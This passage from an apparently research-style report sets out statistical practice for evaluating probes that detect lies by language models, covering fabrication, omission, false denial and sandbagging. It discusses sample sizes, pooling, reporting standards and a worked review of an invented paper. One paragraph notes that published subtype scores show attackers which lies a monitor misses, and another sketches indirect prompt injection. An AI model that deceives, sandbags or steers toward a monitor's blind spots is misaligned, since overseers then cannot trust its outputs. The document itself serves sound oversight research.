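A developer may want to know that a probe flags at most 1% of honest replies for each subtype. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* honest replies is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *r* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no false alarms in 100 honest replies, the true rate could be as high as 3%. Confirming a rate of at most 1% takes about 300 honest replies per subtype with no false alarms, or 2,100 for seven subtypes.

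Three hundred honest replies is a minimum. A probe whose true false alarm rate is 0.5% meets the 1% standard, but it has only a 22% chance of producing no false alarms in 300 honest replies. If the developer allows one false alarm, confirming a rate below 1% takes about 475 replies.

These honest replies also have to be separate from the ones used to set the threshold. If a developer sets a threshold that exactly one of 100 honest replies exceeds, the false positive rate on those replies is 1% by construction. The true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%, and the probe's recall varies with it.

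Matched honest replies may be scarcer than lies. Al Zami and colleagues had 135 honest denials of knowledge for Llama. A detector that flagged none of them could still have an underlying false positive rate of 2.2% on such denials.

### The worst of many rows

When subtypes have few examples, the lowest score in a table, which is the one readers tend to look for, is usually below the true value for that subtype. Suppose a probe's true recall is 0.80 on each of ten subtypes, with 25 lies in each. The standard error of each row is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 25) = 0.08. The lowest of ten normally distributed values is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the worst row should be near 0.80 − 1.54 × 0.08 = 0.68. The best should be near 0.92, a gap of about 0.25 even though true recall is the same on every subtype. The same selection effect inflates the score of the best of sixteen probes.

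Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the common ways of summarising differences between groups all exaggerate them, including the gap between best and worst and the variance across groups. The variance is the easiest to correct:

true variance across groups ≈ observed variance − average squared standard error

If the ten recalls above had a standard deviation of 0.10, the corrected variance would be 0.0100 − 0.0064 = 0.0036, so the estimated standard deviation of the true recalls would be 0.06.

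Researchers often get a confidence interval by bootstrapping, which means resampling their data with replacement and recomputing the result each time. This adds a second layer of sampling noise. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people with a true accuracy of 80% in every group, so the true variance between groups was zero. None of the 95% bootstrap intervals included zero, even when the researchers subtracted the sampling noise once. After they corrected for both layers, 99.7% of the intervals included zero.

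The correction also changed a conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on census records to predict who earned more than $50,000, then compared its recall across racial and age groups. The smallest group made up 0.1% of the test data. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in recall, but the corrected intervals included zero.

Noise can't explain the largest gaps in probe results. Even with 20 lies and 20 honest replies in each set, the gap between Moustafa and colleagues' 0.84 on the convincing game and 0.13 on the knowledge report would be about eight standard errors. For smaller gaps, the simplest check is to retest the lowest-scoring subtype on new examples. If it was lowest only by chance, its score should rise towards the others.

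### Correcting for many comparisons

A similar problem arises when researchers test each row for a significant difference. With ten independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. There are three common corrections:

- Bonferroni divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so each of ten tests needs a p-value of at most 0.005.
- Holm's method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, stopping at the first that fails.
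- Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of false findings among all findings, instead of the chance of any false finding at all. It looks for the largest *k* such that the *k*th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × *k*/10, and accepts the *k* smallest.

Suppose a study compares two probes on ten subtypes, and the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.012 and 0.030, with the rest above 0.05. Two differences are significant under Bonferroni, three under Holm and four under Benjamini–Hochberg. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) recommends Benjamini–Hochberg when there are many tests and the aim is to report which ones show an effect.

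The correction for multiple comparisons must cover every comparison the researchers made, including those left out of the paper. For this reason, *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies the correction to all pairs of models. Comparing sixteen probes with a baseline on ten test sets makes 160 comparisons. If there were no real differences, about eight would still be significant at the 5% level by chance.

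For safety claims, correcting for multiple comparisons can do harm because it makes real failures harder to detect. A claim that a probe works on every subtype doesn't need this correction. If the developer requires the probe to pass a separate test on each subtype at the 5% level, a probe that fails on at least one subtype has at most a 5% chance of passing them all. But good probes will often fail this requirement. If a good probe has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it passes all ten only 11% of the time.

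### Several examples from one prompt

The calculations so far assume that the examples are independent. But researchers often collect several replies to one prompt or write several questions about one scenario, and a probe that detects one of the resulting lies tends to detect the others.

Suppose a probe catches 180 of 200 lies. If the lies are independent, the interval is 0.85 to 0.93. But if they come from 20 scenarios with ten lies each, and the probe catches either all or none of the lies in a scenario, the sample is effectively 18 successes in 20 trials, and the interval is 0.70 to 0.97. For cases in between, the effective number of examples is *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the total number of examples, *m* is the number per scenario, and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same scenario. With *ρ* = 0.5, the 200 lies are equivalent to about 36 independent ones.

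In Miller's results for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. The 9,622 questions therefore gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones. Miller suggests reporting the number of clusters, here passages, beside the number of questions.

One solution is to bootstrap whole scenarios. The researchers draw 20 scenarios with replacement from the original 20, keep every lie and honest reply from each one drawn, and recompute recall or AUROC. They repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Both *evalci* and Krishnamachari use this approach, but Krishnamachari warns that bootstrap intervals become too narrow with fewer than about eight independent units (here, scenarios). In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small clustered datasets, only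 a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage.

### Partial pooling

Researchers can reduce noise in rows with few examples by pulling their estimates towards a common one, a method statisticians call partial pooling. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of doing this in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*.

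Empirical Bayes moves each row towards the average by an amount that depends on how noisy the row is:

pooled estimate = average + *τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²) × (row's score − average)

Here *τ*² is the estimated variance of the true scores across rows, and *σ*² is the sampling variance of the row's score. The score for a row with thousands of examples hardly moves, while the score for a row with five may move most of the way to the average.

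The James–Stein estimator moves every row the same proportion of the way toward the average. In the version Herlihy and colleagues used, that proportion is larger when the rows differ little more than chance would predict.

Structured regression predicts each row's score from the row's attributes. For deception, these could be the form of the lie and the reason for it, so the estimate for a rare combination would also use data from rows that share one of them. The model also has a separate term for each row, and a penalty shrinks all the terms towards zero. With no penalty, the model returns the original scores, and with a very large one, it gives every row the same score. Herlihy and colleagues chose the size of the penalty by cross-validation.

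The researchers tested the methods on hospital admissions of people with diabetes. A model predicted which patients would return within 30 days, and the researchers divided the patients into 32 groups by race, age and gender. They treated 73,988 admissions as the full population, so they knew the true score for each group. They repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 and estimated six metrics for every group, including AUROC and the false negative rate. In a typical sample, nearly half of the groups had fewer than 25 patients.

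All three methods came much closer to the true scores than the unpooled rows did, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Structured regression tended to do best on these small groups, and empirical Bayes was slightly better on the larger ones. Structured regression also produced confidence intervals that were up to 20% narrower and contained the true value at least as often. Herlihy and colleagues knew of no standard way to calculate intervals for the other two methods.

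These results are less reassuring for deception probes. Herlihy and colleagues detected no variation between groups in AUROC or the false negative rate. Pooling works best when groups' true scores are similar, but scores often differ across kinds of lie. They also averaged the errors over groups, so a method could look accurate overall but be badly wrong about one group. They did not test a case where the model fails badly on a single rare group.

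Pooling can hide such a failure. Suppose, as an invented example, that a probe's average recall is 0.85, the true recalls vary across subtypes with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the probe catches only 3 of 10 sandbagging cases, a recall of 0.30. The sampling variance is 0.85 × 0.15 / 10 = 0.01275, so the pooled estimate keeps 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.01275) = 44% of the row's distance from the average. That gives 0.85 − 0.44 × 0.55 = 0.61, about twice the measured recall and just above the row's own Wilson interval of 0.11 to 0.60.

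Borrowing from similar subtypes may not solve this. A regression with a shared term for harmful requests would pull the scores for the two harm-pressure sets toward each other, even though Moustafa and colleagues' shallower probe did far better on one than on the other.

Herlihy and colleagues found a similar effect in commercial speech recognition. The systems made the most errors on Black men and the fewest on white women, and structured regression moved the estimates for both groups towards the average. The estimates moved further when the researchers analysed the data by speaker instead of by audio clip, because there were 4,282 clips but only 105 speakers. Pooled estimates may therefore be useful for predicting average performance or planning the next test, but a developer should not use them to declare performance acceptable on a subtype whose unpooled score is low.

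### When to call a subtype untested

A sparse row should show the number of lies, honest replies and independent scenarios, and the unpooled score with its interval. Whether the row supports a claim depends on where the whole interval falls. Krishnamachari recommends the same approach for claims that two systems perform equally well, and advises fixing the acceptable margin before anyone sees the results.

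Suppose a developer claims that a probe catches at least 80% of the lies in every subtype:

| Caught (invented figures) | 95% interval | Claim of at least 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 180 of 200 | 0.85–0.93 | Supported |
| 18 of 20 | 0.70–0.97 | Untested |
| 12 of 60 | 0.12–0.32 | Contradicted |

The probe has the same measured recall in the first two rows, but 20 lies are too few to support the claim. If a probe catches 90% of the lies in a test, the test needs about 70 independent lies to support a claim that recall is at least 80%. It needs about 200 to support a claim of at least 85%, and about 1,000 for at least 88%.

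Herlihy and colleagues point out that researchers often drop small groups or merge them into a category called "other". In a table of probe results, a merged row could hide an inversion. Keeping the sparse rows and marking them "untested" avoids this. The same label suits subtypes with no usable examples, such as sandbagging in Kumar's study.

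## What do existing reporting standards ask for?

None of the four current standards relevant to probe papers requires results by subtype, although there are several precedents in medicine and computer vision. Two of the standards cover interpretability research, one covers AI evaluations in general, and one covers papers submitted to a large machine-learning conference.

### Precedents in medicine and computer vision

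A medical test's sensitivity is the share of ill patients it detects, the same measure as a probe's recall. Sensitivity depends on which patients take the test, and epidemiologists call this the spectrum effect. *Spectrum Bias in the Evaluation of Diagnostic Tests* (Lachs et al., 1992) studied a dipstick test for urinary tract infections. The test detected 92% of infections in patients whose symptoms made an infection likely, but 56% in other patients. Among uninfected patients, it gave false alarms for 58% of those with suggestive symptoms and 22% of the rest.

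Under STARD 2015, a 30-item guideline for papers on diagnostic tests, authors report how severe the disease was in the patients who had it and which other conditions the remaining patients had. They don't have to analyze how accuracy varied, but if they do, they report the analysis and say whether they planned it in advance. A probe paper that followed the same rules would give the subtype mix for both lies and honest replies, so readers would learn that 90% of the lies were fabrications, but it could leave out the score for each subtype. The US Food and Drug Administration is stricter about clinical trials and, according to Barocas and colleagues, requires separate results by race, gender and age.

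The best-known example in AI is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial systems that classify gender from a photograph. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women made up less than 8% of each of two existing face datasets, so the researchers built their own from the parliamentary websites of three African and three Nordic countries. The gap was largest when results were split by both skin tone and gender, so separate tables for each would have understated it. Barocas and colleagues report that the companies later worked to reduce these disparities.

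A deception breakdown divides the thing the probe is supposed to detect, so medical imaging offers a closer parallel than *Gender Shades*, which divides people into groups. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2020) examines a classifier that finds collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without one. A drain treats a collapsed lung, so the classifier did worse on untreated patients, whom doctors most need to find.

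Such a group can be too small to affect the overall score much. Bissoto and colleagues used an algorithm to look for groups of images that a skin cancer classifier often gets wrong. One group had 738 images, 17 of them malignant, and the classifier was only 5% accurate on it. It must have called at least 94% of the harmless lesions in this group malignant. The group makes up about 1% of the test set, so these errors lower the overall accuracy by only about one percentage point.

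*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposes a short document to accompany each trained model, in which developers report results for each relevant factor and for combinations of factors. The suggested factors are groups of people, instruments such as cameras, and environments such as lighting conditions. Developers could also report results by concept subtype, such as type of deception, but the proposal doesn't call for this.

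### Eleven choices behind a breakdown

Barocas and colleagues list eleven choices that anyone reporting results by group has to make. They wrote about groups of people and used face recognition as their example. The last column of this table applies their list to deception probes.

| Choice | Main options | For a deception probe |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Show that a gap exists, or find its cause | Show that omissions score low, or find out why |
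| Evaluator | The developer or an outsider | The probe's builders or another research group |
| Timing | Before or after release | Before or after the probe starts monitoring users |
| Object | The whole system or one component | The probe with its human reviewers, or the probe alone |
| Place | A laboratory or real use | Provoked lies or live traffic |
| Groups | Single factors or combinations | Omissions, or omissions under pressure |
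| Other factors | Leave as found, hold constant or vary | Topic, length, conversation format |
| Data | Reuse, scrape, take from real use or collect | Liars' Bench, user conversations or newly provoked lies |
| Metrics | Which errors to count, and how to compare them | Missed lies, false alarms |
| Analysis | Scores alone, or scores with uncertainty | AUROCs with or without intervals |
| Openness | Which results, data and code to publish | Subtype scores, or every reply's score |

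An evaluation's goal affects most of the other choices. A confirmatory evaluation tests a hypothesis fixed in advance and accounts for everything else that could explain the result. An exploratory evaluation looks for patterns to test later. Barocas and colleagues consider most well-known disaggregated evaluations exploratory because confirmatory ones are hard to design. The probe studies that report a score for each dataset are mostly exploratory too, since their datasets differ in topic, wording and labelling rules as well as in the kind of lie.

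Accounting for other factors is the hardest part. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested face recognition systems, it found more missed matches for Asian people than for Black or white people. But the time between the two photographs in each pair also differed between groups and may have caused the gap.

Barocas and colleagues describe three ways to deal with this. Researchers can use data that resembles real use, which shows what gaps users will experience but not what causes them. They can hold a factor constant, for example by testing only short replies, but they would then miss a failure that occurs only in long ones. Or they can test every combination of factors, which gives the strongest evidence but needs far more data. Seven subtypes, three reply lengths and two conversation formats make 42 rows, which would require 2,940 lies at 70 per row, as in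 the previous section's example.

Testing one component by itself can also hide failures. A face identification system looks better if researchers test it only on photographs in which another program has already found a face. Similarly, a company might use a probe to choose which replies to send to a detector that needs more compute. If it tested the detector only on those replies, it would not count the lies that the probe had missed.

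The choice of metric changes how large a gap looks. NIST warns that readers pay little attention to differences between numbers close to 100%. Recalls of 99% and 90% look similar, but a probe with 90% recall misses ten times as many lies as one with 99%. Relative figures can instead exaggerate a difference, as with the 20.5% average gain that Natarajan and colleagues reported.

Barocas and colleagues also point out that the public may trust outside evaluators more, but that outsiders can usually see only a system's outputs. But testing a probe requires the model's activations. Outsiders can get these from open-weight models, but for a closed model they need the developer's help.

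### Two standards for interpretability research

In their survey, Barez and colleagues recommend six practices for probing studies. The next table gives an example of a probe that detects only fabrications, tested on a set in which 90% of the lies are fabrications.

| Recommendation | How the fabrication probe would do |
|---|---|
| Compare the probe with a control task | It would do well, because the control score would be low |
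| Use the simplest probe that works | A linear probe would qualify |
| Test whether the model uses the detected information | It could pass on fabrications alone |
| Show the trend across layers as well as the best layer | The overall score at each layer would be enough |
| Don't claim that the model uses information just because a probe finds it | This affects only how the authors word their claims |
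| Repeat the test with other random seeds and data splits | Random splits would keep roughly the same mix and give similar scores |

In a control task, researchers give the training examples random labels and see how well a probe can learn them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. Suppose a probe is 95% accurate on fabrication examples and 50% accurate on omission examples, and its control task accuracy is 50% for both. If fabrication examples make up 90% of the test set, the probe's overall accuracy is 90.5% and its overall selectivity is 40.5 percentage points. Its selectivity is 45 points for fabrications alone and 0 for omissions alone.

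The recommendation on layers comes closest to disaggregated reporting, since following it means reporting more than the single best score, but it divides results by layer, not by subtype. Barez and colleagues also warn against concluding from a probe's low accuracy that the model doesn't represent a property. The same caution applies to a low score on one subtype.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, offer a checklist with seven items. Authors state:

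- exactly what they measured;
- whether their method shows an association, the effect of an intervention, or what would have happened in a particular case under different conditions;
- which of these their claim requires;
- whether the evidence is strong enough for the claim;
- which other explanations they have not ruled out;
- what they varied to test robustness;
- where the result applies and where it does not.

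A strict reader could cite the checklist's item on measurement to ask for the subtype mix. A pooled AUROC of 0.93 measures something different when fabrications make up 90% of the examples than when they make up 30%, so "AUROC for deception" is an incomplete description. But the checklist's example gives only the metric, the concept and the layer. The item on scope doesn't require a separate score for each subtype either. An author could truthfully write that a result covers fabrications, omissions and sandbagging, even if the probe had failed on two of them.

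Elsewhere in the paper, Joshi and colleagues note that probes trained on different datasets may find different directions depending on which part of a concept is most common. This is the effect of the training mix calculated earlier for the difference-of-means probe. They did not make it a checklist item.

The checklist mainly addresses claims that go beyond the evidence, rather than reporting by subtype. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the method justified. That estimate is rough, because seven language models applying the same instructions put the share between 34% and 66%. All seven agreed on the strength of the wording for only 34% of the claims. A rule about subtype scores would be easier to check, since a reviewer can see whether a table has a row for omissions.

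### Two broader standards

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, present a reporting format and a website that applies it to about 102,000 published results. Each score has a path with up to five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite index, a benchmark, a split (a subcategory, such as algebra within a mathematics test) and a metric. Ten of the twelve people they interviewed raised or discussed the detail lost when a report gives only a model, a benchmark and a score.

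This structure suits deception probes fairly well. Researchers could enter Liars' Bench as the benchmark, the convincing game as a split and AUROC as the metric. But they could also enter only a pooled score, because Reuel and colleagues chose not to require any field or set a pass mark. The path also does not record which honest replies the researchers compared with the lies, although AUROC depends on that choice.

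The website also flags results that lack the settings needed to repeat them. At a minimum, these are temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and the maximum length of a reply. Neither setting identifies the layer a probe reads. Al Zami and colleagues' probe scored 0.109 at one layer and 0.936 at another on the same lies, and a report of either score could pass this check without naming the layer.

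NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, requires authors to complete a checklist. In the 2025 version, authors say whether they report error bars or similar information and whether they discuss limitations. The guidance advises them to consider what affects performance, such as poor lighting in face recognition. An author who follows this advice might mention that a probe fails to detect omissions, but doesn't have to report its score on them. Authors can also answer "no" to a question if they justify the answer.

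A paper could therefore satisfy all four standards with a pooled AUROC as its only measure of detection.

### What researchers and developers publish

Many probe researchers already publish more than these standards require. Natarajan and colleagues, Moustafa and colleagues, and Kumar all report results for separate test sets, but they divide the results mainly by dataset, and a dataset can contain several kinds of lie. Summaries may also omit the separate scores, as the lay summary by Natarajan and colleagues does.

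In *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026), Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes for cyber misuse on long inputs, conversations with several turns and attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. They found that probes could fail when moved from short inputs to long ones. Joshi and colleagues cite the paper as a good example of claims that match the evidence. Its tests compare forms of input, which is useful to anyone running a monitor. Comparing types of misuse, such as writing malware and stealing passwords, would show a different kind of weakness.

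Developers generally publish little about how they test their models. Reuel and colleagues found 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and an outside group had published results. On average, the developers supplied 0.0% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, compared with 16.6% for the outside groups. Reporting results by subtype takes more work than listing a temperature setting, so few developers are likely to do it voluntarily. For 98.2% of all pairs in the collection they studied, only one party has published results, so readers can seldom check one report against another.

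### Length and cost

A table of scores for seven subtypes adds only a few lines to a paper, and researchers can put the details in an appendix. Reuel and colleagues' website has a short summary in plain language and a more detailed view for researchers. A probe paper could similarly give its headline score in the abstract and the subtype scores in the results.

Obtaining the data for each subtype takes more work than reporting the results. Each subtype needs labelled lies and matched honest replies, and collecting new examples is the slowest and most expensive of the options Barocas and colleagues consider. Researchers who already have labels for each subtype have much less work to do, because they can calculate the extra scores from replies they have already tested.

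In practice, a recommendation to add subtypes to a voluntary form might have little effect unless conferences or journals enforced it. Reuel and colleagues observe that developers have not widely adopted documentation they have to fill in by hand. The median benchmark in their collection has 10.7% of the recommended information, or about 3 of 28 fields.

### Simple comparisons

A single score lets readers rank probes quickly, while two subtype scores may not produce a clear winner. But a single ranking depends on the weights chosen, which readers may not know. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, examined 135,634 votes from LMArena, a website where users compare answers from two language models. About 30% of the prompts concerned software development or AI, and the ranking of models changed with the type of prompt. More than 1,000 prompts were simple greetings, yet users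 picked a winner in 79% of those comparisons, and all of these votes counted towards the overall ranking.

Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets users choose which kinds of prompt matter to them and recalculates the ranking. In a study with ten participants, the tool helped people interpret the rankings more critically. The study was too small to show that they chose better models as a result.

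Subtype scores can make probe comparisons more useful in the same way. The first of the two invented probes from earlier had AUROCs of 0.98 on fabrications, 0.55 on omissions and 0.40 on sandbagging, and the second had 0.94, 0.80 and 0.80. Suppose a fraction *f* of the lies are fabrications and the rest are 60% omissions and 40% sandbagging. The first probe's pooled score is 0.98*f* + 0.49(1 − *f*), and the second's is 0.94*f* + 0.80(1 − *f*). These are equal at *f* = 0.31/0.35, or about 0.89, so the first probe has the higher pooled score only if fabrications make up more than about 89% of the lies. Readers couldn't work out this threshold from the pooled scores of 0.931 and 0.926 alone.

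This calculation requires both probes to have been tested on the same subtypes and the same honest replies. If every research group defines omission differently, readers can't compare the rows or safely compare the headline scores. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which several organisations had reported results for the same model on the same metric. In 94 of them, the scores differed by more than the website's 5% threshold for flagging disagreement.

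### Selective reading and misuse

Reporting a score for each subtype lets developers advertise the best score and critics quote the worst. Subtypes with few examples make this easier because their scores are noisier. STARD's distinction between planned and exploratory analyses helps readers judge such claims, but it doesn't prevent people from quoting a single score out of context.

Researchers who publish only a headline score can still report selectively, by choosing between a pooled score and an equal-weight mean after seeing both. With the full table, readers can see how much that choice matters.

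A more serious concern is that attackers could use published results to evade probes that monitor models in use. If a table shows that a monitor catches 90% of fabrications and 5% of false denials, an attacker can see that false denials are likely to go unnoticed. Barocas and colleagues describe a similar problem with datasets. The *Gender Shades* researchers restricted their dataset to non-commercial research to prevent misuse, but this also stopped companies from using it to check their own systems. A developer could give the full table to independent auditors and publish a shorter version, though the public would then have to rely on the auditors' judgement.

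## What should a reviewer require before accepting a claim?

A reviewer can ask for one table, compare it with the wording of the claim, and ask the authors to narrow the claim wherever the table doesn't support it. The procedure below is a proposal based on the evidence so far, and no journal, conference or developer has adopted it as a standard.

### The minimum table

The table has one row for each subtype. To fill it in, authors need labelled lies and matched honest replies for every subtype, plus one set of ordinary honest replies to compare with all the lies. They set the threshold on a separate set of ordinary honest replies.

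| Column | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Number of lies and honest replies | A score based on a handful of examples |
| Share of the training and test data | A common subtype that carries the pooled score |
| AUROC with a 95% interval | A subtype on which the probe is weak or inverted |
| Recall at a stated false positive rate | A good ranking that catches few lies at a usable threshold |
| False positive rate on matched honest replies | A probe that responds to the setting or phrasing instead of the lie |
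| AUROC of a text-only baseline | A score that wording alone could produce |
| AUROC with the subtype held out of training | A probe that works only on kinds of lie it has seen |

Below the subtype scores, the table should also list the pooled score, the equal-weight mean and the worst subtype score. If the pooled score and the mean differ widely, the result depends on the subtype mix. The worst subtype score shows a failure that both averages can hide.

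Authors can fill in most of these columns by counting, but the last two depend on choices that can make the probe look better than it is. For example, a probe can easily beat a weak text-only baseline. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to check whether a model has already seen a benchmark's questions, therefore requires the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences, and a control with random labels.

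*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a baseline that takes little computing power. It trained classifiers on the probe's data splits, using four kinds of input: single words, single words plus adjacent pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and text length alone. It then reported the best of the four as the baseline. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* also tried several word-count classifiers and kept the best one.

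Even a good word-count baseline may not be the strongest one, so a reviewer should also ask for a comparison with other easily computed signals, such as the model's own uncertainty, where they are available. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tested a probe that predicts how sensitive a language model is to shortcuts in physics problems. The probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than a word-count classifier's, but only 0.033 higher than that of a baseline fitted to the model's own uncertainty, and the 95% interval for that second difference ran from −0.074 to 0.141. With 10% false positives, the probe missed 71% of the sensitive cases and the uncertainty baseline missed 64%.

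The baseline must also be measured on text from the same language model as the probe. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, classifiers that saw only text scored 0.78 on instructed lies by Mistral and 0.91 on those by Gemma. A probe that scored 0.95 on both would improve on the baseline by 0.17 for Mistral but only 0.04 for Gemma. The same paper's contour plots show the best of 64 runs on the test set, while its line plots show the mean of the 64. A reviewer should ask whether a table reports the best run or the mean.

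The held-out column comes from retraining the probe once for each subtype, with that subtype left out of the training data. Al Zami and colleagues did something similar with six datasets, training a probe on five and testing it on the sixth each time. The average AUROC was 0.850, or 0.915 without the harm-pressure knowledge report. If both averages come from the same probes, the AUROC on the knowledge report was about 6 × 0.850 − 5 × 0.915 = 0.53, barely better than guessing. The column therefore needs a figure for each subtype as well as the average.

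Holding out a common subtype also shrinks the training set, which can lower the score by itself. Authors can check for this by training another probe on the same number of examples, drawn from the full mix of subtypes.

### Three tiers of claim

*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) is the closest precedent for matching claims to evidence. It concerns probes for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. The paper lists what authors must report and which claims they may then make. They may write that a probe distinguishes clean inputs from a particular attack on a particular data split, but not that it detects malicious content if a classifier using only metadata, such as prompt length, already separates the two classes almost perfectly.

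For deception probes, three tiers would cover most claims:

| Wording of the claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| "Separates these datasets" | A row for each subtype, with counts, shares, AUROC and recall |
| "Detects these kinds of deception" | The same, plus matched honest replies and text-only baselines |
| "Detects deception" | All of the above, plus held-out subtypes and a defence of the subtype list |

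The result has to support the claim, not just fill in a column. Authors should say in advance what counts as detection, for example a recall of at least 80% at a false positive rate of 1%. In that case, the whole confidence interval for recall should lie above 80%.

A claim in the first tier is about particular examples. The authors should specify which lies and which honest replies it covers, since a probe may separate false denials from ordinary conversation without separating them from true denials.

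The second tier is enough for most practical uses. Natarajan and colleagues advise organisations to decide which kinds of deception worry them and test probes on matching scenarios instead of general benchmarks. A company worried about hidden safety incidents needs good evidence that a probe detects omissions. It can still buy a probe that fails on sycophancy, as long as it knows about the failure.

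A third-tier claim covers kinds of deception that nobody has tested. Held-out scores give some evidence for it, but only if the listed subtypes are varied enough to represent the untested ones. The paper should explain where its categories came from, which ones it leaves out and why, and whether the held-out subtypes differ from those in training. For example, holding out chess games is a weak test if the training data includes another task in which the model pretends to be incompetent.

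In their defence, authors also have to state which sense of "deception" they mean. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. Authors without such examples can still make a claim about lies. *Liars' Bench* takes this approach, which covers a broader set of behaviours than strategic deception.

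No tier covers claims about how the model works. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a probe that predicts whether a model will refuse a request. That result supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from a layer's activations, but not the claim that the layer computes the refusal. The same limit would apply to a deception probe with perfect scores on every subtype.

### A worked review

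Suppose a reviewer receives a paper with this invented abstract: "We train a linear probe on the activations of a large language model. On 1,000 lies, the probe reaches an AUROC of 0.94. It detects deception, including fabrication, omission, denial of knowledge and sandbagging."

The reviewer asks for the minimum table. The authors compare all the lies with the same 2,000 ordinary honest replies, at a threshold that flags 1% of those replies. They had split the lies at random into 2,000 for training and 1,000 for testing, so both sets have the same mix of subtypes.

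| Subtype (invented figures) | Lies | Matched honest replies | Share of training and test lies | AUROC (95% interval) | Recall | Matched honest replies flagged | Text-only AUROC | Held-out AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 850 | 400 | 85% | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 90% | 2% | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Omission | 70 | 100 | 7% | 0.62 (0.55–0.69) | 10% | 3% | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Denial of knowledge | 60 | 100 | 6% | 0.91 (0.85–0.95) | 80% | 78% | 0.92 | 0.38 |
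| Sandbagging | 20 | 50 | 2% | 0.45 (0.33–0.57) | 5% | 4% | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Pooled | 1,000 | 650 | 100% | 0.94 (0.93–0.95) | 82% | 14% | 0.71 | – |
| Equal-weight mean | | | | 0.74 | 46% | 22% | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Worst row | | | | 0.45 | 5% | 78% | – | 0.38 |

The second sentence of the abstract is correct. The four AUROCs, weighted by their shares, give 0.833 + 0.043 + 0.055 + 0.009 = 0.94. The narrow interval around this figure is also correct, but it covers only sampling error for this mix of lies.

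The third sentence fails. Its four examples fare differently, so the reviewer goes through them one at a time.

The evidence that the probe detects fabrications is strong. It detects 765 of 850, and the interval for its recall, 88–92%, is entirely above a standard of 80%. It flags only 8 of the 400 matched honest replies, and its AUROC is far above the text-only baseline.

For denial of knowledge, the probe has apparently learned to recognize denials, whether or not they are false. It flags 80% of false denials (48 of 60) and 78% of true ones (78 of 100). A classifier that uses only the words does slightly better than the probe, and when the training data contains no denials, the probe ranks them below ordinary honest replies. AUROC and recall are almost as good for this subtype, so a paper that reported only those two metrics would probably have its claim accepted.

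On omissions, the probe's AUROC is only 0.02 above the text-only baseline, and it catches 7 of 70. On sandbagging, it catches 1 of 20. Although 20 lies is a small sample, the interval for recall is 1% to 24%, which is low enough to reject the claim that the probe detects this kind of deception. The interval for the AUROC includes 0.5, so the sample is too small to show whether the probe's ranking is inverted or just random.

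The held-out column also rules out the general claim. Its highest score is 0.74, for fabrication, but holding out fabrication leaves only 300 of the 2,000 training lies. The reviewer therefore asks for a probe trained on 300 lies from the full mix. If that probe scores 0.95 on fabrications, most of the fall from 0.98 to 0.74 comes from the missing subtype, not the smaller training set.

The authors could replace their last two sentences with these: "On 1,000 lies, 85% of them fabrications, the probe has a pooled AUROC of 0.94. It catches 90% of fabrications at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary honest replies and 2% of matched honest replies. It misses most omissions and nearly all sandbagging, and it flags true and false denials of knowledge at about the same rate. When we leave fabrications out of training, its AUROC on them falls to 0.74."

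The revised abstract makes a second-tier claim about one kind of deception. If the title calls the probe a deception detector, it should change too, since many readers will see only the title. The experiment needs no changes, and a company worried about invented sources could still find the probe useful.

### When examples are scarce

Authors with only 30 examples of sandbagging have to divide them between training and testing. The usual 80/20 split would leave six for testing. If the probe caught five of the six, the interval for recall would run from 0.44 to 0.97. If it caught 17 of 20 test examples, the interval would run from 0.64 to 0.95.

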